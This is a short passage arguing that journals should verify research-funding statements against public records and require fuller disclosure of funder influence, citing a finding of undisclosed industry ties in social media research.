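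Research-funding statements need better enforcement and better content. Most leading journals already ask for them, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues found many social media papers with undisclosed industry ties. Journals could compare authors' statements with public records before publication. Besides the funder's name, they could ask authors to disclose who chose the question, who controlled the data and whether the funder could block publication. These details help readers judge whether the money could have changed the result.
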